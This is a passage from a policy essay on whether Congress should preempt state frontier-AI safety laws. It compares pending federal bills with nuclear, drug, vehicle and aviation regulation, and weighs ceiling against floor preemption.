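Someone still has to judge how much risk is tolerable, because "adequate" doesn't mean perfectly safe. But the rule helps with preemption because it lets the federal government decide whether a plant is safe enough and the states decide whether it is worth having.

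The July text of the FRONTIER Act combines those decisions, since its licensed assessors would weigh a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk. They would apply this standard to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An assessor could lose its license if a model it had approved fell short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives assessors a good reason to be strict about risk, but the bill doesn't specify whose benefits count or whether lost jobs reduce them.

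Under this standard, a state's economic law can change the result of a federal safety assessment. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that would cost $20 billion, an expected cost of $20 million a year. If assessors anticipate $3 billion a year in benefits, the model passes easily. If states then banned its most profitable uses and the benefits fell to $15 million, the same model with the same safeguards would fail. These numbers are extreme, and few real models would be so close to failing, but a smaller fall in benefits could still affect how much protection an assessor demanded.

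A developer could therefore argue that an ordinary labor law had a direct effect on the safety level the developer had to meet. Reactor owners couldn't make that argument, because a plant had to meet the same standard of adequate protection even when a state reduced its revenue.

Ball and Rozenshtein argue that the federal government should weigh benefits against risks because one state's view of that trade-off may not represent the country. They think California is especially likely to decide for everyone, since most of the leading developers are there. This is a fair argument for making one national decision, but it doesn't help a judge tell economic regulation from safety regulation once the safety standard includes economics.

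Congress could instead follow the nuclear structure by setting a maximum acceptable risk regardless of benefits. Assessors would then weigh benefits only when considering safeguards beyond those needed to meet that limit. The bill's emergency powers are already closer to this, since its definition of an imminent catastrophic risk doesn't mention benefits.

### Few developers and large data centers

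Frontier AI does resemble nuclear power in how few organizations can build it. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, the government might assess models faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors could. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Close supervision is practical on that scale. Putting two resident inspectors in each of five companies, as the NRC does at each plant, would take only ten people, plus a larger staff to support them.

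Frontier training also takes place in very large data centers, which need land, water and a lot of electricity. States and localities have much of the control over all three, as they do for reactors. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. Opponents of data centers cite utility bills, water use and air pollution, the kinds of concerns that nuclear law leaves to the states.

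This power gives states some leverage over AI, but less than they have over reactors. A state that refuses a reactor avoids having its accidents and waste within the state. If a county refuses a data center, the developer can train the same model in another state or abroad and sell it online to the county's residents. Refusals would constrain developers mainly if there were so many that developers ran short of sites and power.

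A locality also couldn't easily exchange a building permit for safety promises. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a county could still reject a data center because of its water use. But if the county offered a permit on the condition that an outside auditor examine the developer's models for catastrophic risk, the developer could argue that the Act preempted the condition, because its limits on state audit rules also bind local governments. Nuclear law has the same oddity, since a state can halt new reactors on economic grounds but can't require a thicker containment wall.

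### Liability and insurance

Nuclear compensation law is a more promising model in some ways, because it combines federal and state law without assigning the whole subject to either government. Since 1988, people injured in a nuclear accident have been able to sue in federal court. The judge applies the liability rules of the state where the accident happened, unless they conflict with the federal compensation statute. Each plant's insurance pays first, reactor owners then contribute jointly, and federal law caps the total.

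Trout proposes a similar but stricter system for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. American nuclear law lets parties other than the plant's operator be liable, but the plant's insurance covers the damage no matter who is at fault. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

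Developers would also have to buy insurance. Without it, Trout argues, a company has too little reason to worry about damage larger than it could pay for, and the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the risk. Insurers would have few past disasters to base prices on, so they would have to study how a model might cause one.

Nuclear insurers already work this way and send specialized engineers to inspect plants. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which does its own inspections. In one case, a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored warnings, and the institute got them fired by sharing those warnings with the company's board and the NRC.

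A court can apply a threshold for liability more easily than a regulator can apply one before release, because the court knows the number of victims. Trout gives up some of this certainty by including near misses, but similar attacks then receive similar treatment. If a model helped someone release a pathogen at a concert, the attack could count as a critical AI occurrence whether it had 38 victims or 64.

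Ball and Rozenshtein would protect developers much more. They would let states, at most, presume that users are responsible for what they do with a model unless evidence showed otherwise. They argue that nobody yet knows what reasonable safety standards for general-purpose AI are. That is a good objection to making liability depend on whether developers took reasonable care, but it is less persuasive against Trout's proposal, in which developers pay even if they were careful. Their concern about open-weight models is harder to answer, since developers would have to pay for what strangers did with models the developers no longer controlled.

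### Vehicles, drugs and aircraft

Congress has divided authority over other technologies in different ways.

| Subject | Mainly federal | Mainly state or local |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Radiation safety of building and running plants | Need for power, rates and land use |
| Motor vehicles | Design and performance of new vehicles | Drivers, registration and traffic rules |
| Drugs | Approval of drugs and their labels | Medical and pharmacy practice |
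| Aviation | Aircraft, crews and flights | Land use around airports |

The line for motor vehicles works because a car and its driver are usually easy to tell apart. Ball and Rozenshtein point out that people understand the difference between a crash caused by a driver looking at a phone and one caused by bad brakes. An unsupervised AI agent resembles a car that is its own driver. Self-driving cars already have this problem, since a state driving test for one would be a test of its design.

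Even for ordinary cars, judges have had trouble with lawsuits about design. Congress preserved common-law claims against carmakers, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a suit over a missing airbag, because regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), regulators had also given carmakers a choice, but the Court looked at their reasons, found that preserving the choice was not an important federal aim, and allowed a suit over a lap belt.

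Vehicle emissions law avoids some of this sorting by giving one state special treatment. California limited car emissions before the federal government did, and when Congress overrode state rules in 1967, it let only California seek permission to keep its own. Fu and Phillips-Robins observe that the industry could tolerate two standards but not more. Congress could treat SB 53 the same way, although Ball and Rozenshtein would object that Californians would still set rules that affect everyone.

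Drug law fits the FRONTIER Act's safety standard better than nuclear law does, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also weighs benefits against risks. But the FDA weighs mostly medical benefits and harms, and it approves a drug for particular uses listed on the label. Nobody could list every use of a general-purpose model. Most people also use chatbots without a professional first judging whether they should, as a doctor does when prescribing a drug.

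The drug system also shows that federal approval doesn't have to end state liability. A musician lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and a Vermont jury awarded her damages for inadequate warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the award even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. Congress could likewise require federal approval of frontier models and still let injured people sue under state law.

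Aviation law divides federal from state and local authority partly by physical location, which is less helpful for software. Federal control of aviation can also displace laws that have nothing to do with safety. Burbank, California, banned jets from taking off from its airport between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. so that residents could sleep. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that federal control of aviation preempted the curfew. Similarly broad federal control of AI could displace a state rule that protected teenagers from late-night chatbot conversations, even if the rule had no connection to catastrophe.

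Other statutes divide enforcement as well as the power to make rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) compared GAAIA with the Clean Air Act and COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy. Under GAAIA, state attorneys general would help enforce one federal standard, so that developers would not escape it when the federal government failed to act. COPPA is the closer comparison, because the Clean Air Act mostly lets states set stricter limits for factories and power plants. Joint enforcement would let the federal and state governments punish a developer for the same violation, but Congress would still have to specify which state rules the federal standard replaced.

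## Whether overlapping harms defeat the line

Fraud, hacking and dishonest models are awkward to place on either side of a line between catastrophic and ordinary harm. A critic could build a general argument on cases like these, to the effect that Congress can't reserve catastrophic-risk safety to the federal government at all:

1. A preempted field needs a boundary that courts can apply.
2. The catastrophic and ordinary harms of general-purpose AI often have the same causes and the same remedies.
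3. Most state AI laws are therefore mixed laws, meaning that they serve both aims, or regulate one kind of harm and affect the other.
4. A court must place a mixed law either inside the federal field or outside it.
5. If mixed laws fall inside, the field swallows most state AI law. If they fall outside, a state can regulate catastrophic-risk safety by giving some other reason, and the field protects nothing.

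### How clear the boundary has to be

Judges don't need a perfectly clear boundary to apply a legal distinction. Karas found the Indian Point case close, but federal law clearly controls the thickness of a reactor's containment wall, and states clearly control electricity rates. AI has clear cases too. A rule that makes developers hire auditors to check their safeguards against biological weapons concerns catastrophic risk, and a rule about layoff notices doesn't. A few borderline cases aren't enough to defeat the distinction, just as they haven't led courts to stop separating federal from state authority over nuclear power, or negligence from accident.

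Time is a bigger problem for AI than for reactors, though. The trial judge in the Indian Point case ruled 25 months after New York enacted its ban. GAAIA's preemption clause would have lasted 36 months, so a case of that length would have left a state or developer 11 months to use the ruling. Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that three years before he was writing, the public had never used ChatGPT. A boundary that takes two years of litigation to clarify may therefore be good enough for a power plant but nearly useless for a chatbot. Legislators and developers would need one they could mostly apply without going to court.

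### How many state laws are mixed

Catastrophic and ordinary harms share causes more often than remedies. A $2,000 scam and a $1.2 billion one rely on the same skill at deceiving people. But a prison sentence for the scammer, a refund for the victim and a notice from the bank don't change the model. The remedies overlap mainly when a government tells the developer how the model itself must behave, for example by requiring honesty training or filters on hacking help.

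Whether most state AI laws are mixed depends on how much a law must affect safety to count as mixed. If any effect is enough, nearly every law is mixed, even a minimum wage law. If the law must have a direct and substantial effect on decisions about catastrophic risk, as the test in *English* would require, probably few state AI laws are mixed.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that favors preemption, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bullock expects the vast majority of state AI bills that pass to put no meaningful burden on developers. Such laws are unlikely to change developers' safeguards.

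The argument seems to change the meaning of "mixed" halfway through. Showing that most state laws are mixed requires the loose meaning, but showing that a federal field would cover them requires the strict one.

However, a count of laws can be misleading. If only seven of those 131 laws governed what models may tell people, the seven might still matter more than the other 124 combined. Their number may also grow. Bullock predicts that as AI becomes more capable and its risks harder to deny, states will pass laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026.

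A court can also strike down one clause of a mixed law, or bar one use of it, and leave the rest in force. Federal law defeated the Minnesota nuclear worker's discrimination claim, for example, but the state's disability law continued to protect workers elsewhere.

The fear that federal preemption of a whole field would displace ordinary state law still has some basis. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that a document from Representative Trahan's office listed AB 2013, California's training-data law, among the laws that GAAIA would preempt. That law has little to do with mass casualties. But it would be preempted because the drafters chose to preempt state regulation of model development, whatever harm that regulation was meant to address, and not because a judge had tried and failed to separate overlapping harms.

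### One act under several laws

Another reply to the argument is that one act often falls under several bodies of law, as bank robbery falls under both federal and state law. That is true, but it helps only if both governments keep their authority, and an exclusive federal field is meant to stop states from adding their own rules. The example shows that Congress could do without exclusivity, but not that an exclusive field can have a workable boundary.

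Even when harms overlap, a statute can separate the duties it imposes. After a very large AI scam, the federal government might require an audit of the developer's safeguards against catastrophic risk, while a state might require the company that ran the chatbot to refund its customers. Both duties arise from the same scam, but a lawyer can tell them apart without counting victims or deciding how many incidents there were. The July text of the FRONTIER Act took this approach by reserving three regulatory tasks.

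The critic can respond that these replies only move the dispute elsewhere. Congress would protect the clear cases with a savings clause, and lawyers would then argue about that clause. Ambiguities in the July text, such as the word "new", show how easily this happens.

That prediction is surely right, but the size of the burden depends on the number of disputes. If states kept passing 131 AI laws a year and 5 percent of them raised a serious preemption question, courts would get six or seven new disputes annually, and the early rulings would settle some of the later ones. If 60 percent did, there would be about 79, and legislatures might stop trying. A list of duties should keep the number closer to the lower figure than a field defined by the kind of harm would, because fewer state laws deal with audits than with risks.

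Some of the damage wouldn't show up in court records. A state attorney general with a small staff may decline to enforce a valid law against a developer with billions of dollars in revenue. A legislature may also remove the useful part of a bill because its lawyers aren't sure that part would hold up in court.

### The case for federal control

Even a workable line could be a bad idea, so Congress would need a reason to draw one. Bullock's reason is that the federal government should start building expertise in AI regulation now. He thinks AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, possibly within two, and that serious regulation may then be necessary. In his view, only the federal government has the resources and, in practice, the constitutional authority to carry it out, and an agency can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few months.

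His example is auditing. Illinois requires frontier developers to hire auditors with "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", but its statute doesn't explicitly empower any agency to write rules defining that competence. Developers pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete for business by causing as little trouble as possible. Under GAAIA, a federal agency could have licensed auditors, revoked their licenses and written rules about conflicts of interest. He has a similar complaint about California's transparency law, SB 53. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices in cursory, general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

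Bullock admits that all this assumes a Commerce Department willing to do the work, and notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. His argument also supports federal regulation better than it supports *exclusive* federal regulation. A federal agency could license good auditors, and Illinois could keep its own law and require developers to use them.

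The demand for one rulebook is a more direct argument for exclusivity. MeriTalk reported that Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported GAAIA, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than 90 percent of that, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that he predicts would come from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

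The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and a field limited to catastrophic risk would leave most of those in force. It is unclear how much a single rulebook for catastrophic risk alone would save, but the saving is probably modest for now because there are only three frontier laws and their wording is nearly the same.

Dean Ball, who made the earlier case for preemption with Rozenshtein, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that even if state laws never contradicted one another, their number and variety would distract developers and end up limiting the technology. He concedes that preemption is awkward when nobody agrees on what federal policy should be, but he thinks AI is too new for most legislation and wants to slow the states down while people work out what they want.

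Ball would bar states from passing laws aimed at AI developers for three years on four subjects: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. In return, developers with large research budgets would have to publish how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish how they intend those models to behave, and what they change for children. Laws that aren't specific to AI would still apply, including the common law under which injured people sue. A state could still tell therapists or schools how to use AI, but it couldn't make developers change their systems just to serve customers in that state.

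An advantage of this approach is that judges could apply it without defining a catastrophe. They would decide whether a law targeted developers and whether it concerned a subject such as mental health. Bullock thinks the mental health category is much too broad and should focus on AI systems that provide therapy, but he otherwise thinks the balance is about right.

Under Ball's proposal, developers would accept new duties about frontier risk in exchange for escaping state laws on different subjects, such as pricing and discrimination. Bullock's general rule is that preemption should match the scope of the federal policy. If Congress protected whistleblowers and required transparency from frontier developers, it could displace state laws on the same subjects, but it would have no reason to displace state rules on self-driving cars.

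Bullock calls a one-to-one exchange of frontier safety rules "a very reasonable compromise". He thinks an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would stop opposing GAAIA if its preemption were clearly that narrow. Such an exchange also makes the overlap easier to manage, because a judge can compare two rules on the same subject, such as audits, without having to work out the limits of a whole field of harm.

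### What the states would lose

Bullock objects to broad preemption mainly because it would block state laws that haven't been written yet. GAAIA would have blocked some of the laws he expects states to pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. In his view, supporters of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws always meant them as a foundation for stronger ones. Legislating on AI has been much easier for states than for Congress, so he fears that a federal framework adequate for 2026 would stay in place long after it had become too weak.

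Bullock uses the history of electricity to explain why he distrusts early boundaries. American cities regulated electric power at first, when generators had to be within a few miles of their customers. States began to take over in 1907, after alternating current made long-distance transmission practical. In 1935, after courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress put wholesale power sales between states under federal control and left retail sales to the states. Someone dividing these powers in 1890 would have had to foresee the grid. Similarly, nobody could have sensibly assigned responsibility for airport noise before there were large airports.

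He therefore wants Congress to preempt one narrow category of state law at a time, once it knows how it wants to regulate that category. For AI, he thinks even three years of preemption may be too long and suggests two. He acknowledges that this approach would let some bad state laws take effect, and early rules can be hard to get rid of. Ball considers that an enormous risk and compares the quality of state lawmaking on AI to a spin of a roulette wheel. The two disagree partly about which mistake would be easier to undo, and a short time limit on preemption offers some protection against either one.

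Unions object to trading away protections that people already have or might soon get. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, told reporters that "any attempt to tie the hands of states" in protecting workers was unacceptable, according to MeriTalk. The gains and losses from such a trade can fall on different people. Everyone might get a slightly lower chance of dying in a biological attack, while an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool loses a way to complain. This is a serious objection to GAAIA and to Ball's exchange. It applies much less to a field confined to catastrophic risk, which would leave hiring laws unchanged.

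In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give a reason to worry about even a narrow line. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organizations, more than capability, to determine how fast its effects arrive. They want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

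State and local governments are responsible for much of that resilience, such as spare hospital beds and backups at water utilities. A narrow federal field wouldn't take away any state's power over hospitals or utilities. But it might lead state officials to see AI catastrophes as a federal responsibility and put off preparing for them. Legislators can guard against that by funding the preparation, though a preemption clause wouldn't in itself prompt them to do so.

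### Ceilings and floors

A precise boundary matters most when federal law sets a ceiling. A ceiling bars stricter state rules within its field, so a stricter state law's survival depends on whether a judge places it in that field. A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, so a stricter state law that covers both catastrophic and other harms survives however a judge classifies it.

Suppose federal law required developers to test frontier models for deception once before release, and a state consumer law required the same test every month. If the federal law set a floor, the state law would stand whether a judge classified it as catastrophic-risk safety, where it would be stricter than the floor, or as consumer protection, which the federal statute wouldn't reach. If the federal law set a ceiling, classifying the state law as catastrophic-risk safety would end the monthly tests.

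If federal law sets a floor, classification still matters for weaker state laws, but usually not much. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report incidents, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. A developer that met the federal deadline would also meet California's, so it would have little reason to sue over which one applied.

Nuclear safety law is a ceiling, which is why Minnesota lost its stricter limit on radioactive discharges. Had Congress set a floor, Minnesota would probably have won, and nobody would have had to decide whether its purpose was safety. Much of the difficulty of separating catastrophic risk from other harms therefore comes from the decision to copy this feature of nuclear law. (The EU avoids the difficulty in another way, by putting both kinds of rules in one statute.)

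Under a federal floor, someone has to judge whether a state rule is stricter. Deadlines are easy to compare, but disclosure rules can be harder. A state might order developers to publish detailed test results that federal law keeps confidential, such as how far a model can guide a novice toward a pathogen. Publication would let outside scientists check the company's work, but it might also help an attacker choose a model, so it is hard to say whether the state rule is more protective. Conflict preemption would normally still apply as well, so even a stricter state order would be preempted if no developer could obey both it and a federal order.

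A floor would also give advocates of a single rulebook only part of what they want. Broadband Breakfast asks whether it would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now. That depends on how the state rules differ. If three states require incident reports within 24, 48 and 72 hours, a developer can satisfy all of them by filing within 24 hours. But if each state requires an audit by someone it has licensed, the developer may have to pay for three audits. Since developers mostly offer one model nationwide, the strictest state would often set the rule for everyone, which is Ball and Rozenshtein's complaint about California.

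### The proposals of late 2026

In autumn 2026, federal bills moved from preemption ceilings toward floors. Broadband Breakfast reported that on November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, which changes the July clause to "floor preemption" so that more protective state laws would survive. As of November 29, she had not released the full text, and its definition of "more protective" will matter a lot. Representative Obernolte, who introduced the July version, has not formally joined the new one, but Trahan says they are still talking, according to Hashim and colleagues.

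On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." Her support suggests that Democrats aren't alone in wanting to protect state authority, although she is the bill's only Republican backer.

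The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. It would also let federal officials limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. By contrast, the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Like Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, it relies on independent organizations to assess models.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem. Under a ceiling that took effect immediately, developers could have spent those 18 months with neither state rules nor federal replacements. Under a floor, state laws would still apply during that time.

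If the MONITOR Act leaves stronger state laws in place, federal approval of an advanced model wouldn't guarantee that its developer could offer it in every state, much as an NRC license never guaranteed a reactor's owner that California would accept the plant. A developer with federal approval might still argue that a state's extra conditions obstructed Congress's purpose. A clear statement in the bill that it preserves stronger state laws would help the state rebut that argument.

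| Proposal | Main federal controls | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Displaced in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Independent assessments, power to block dangerous models | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing, safety standards, limits on capability growth | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Survive |
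| Senate draft, September | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models | Overridden, scope unpublished |

The Senate draft is the exception. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

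The negotiators had published no text, so the reach of the override is unknown. If it covered every state AI law, it would be far broader than the federal duty and would fail Bullock's test of matching scope. If it covered only state laws on catastrophic risk, judges would face the overlap problem with less help than the July FRONTIER text would give them. A general duty of care doesn't list any tasks, so a developer could argue that almost any state rule about a model's design interfered with how it had chosen to meet that duty. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the bill appeared far from a deal by early October.

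The White House has also tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". But only Congress can create a preempted field. Any House and Senate bills that haven't passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress convenes, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress with a Democratic House.
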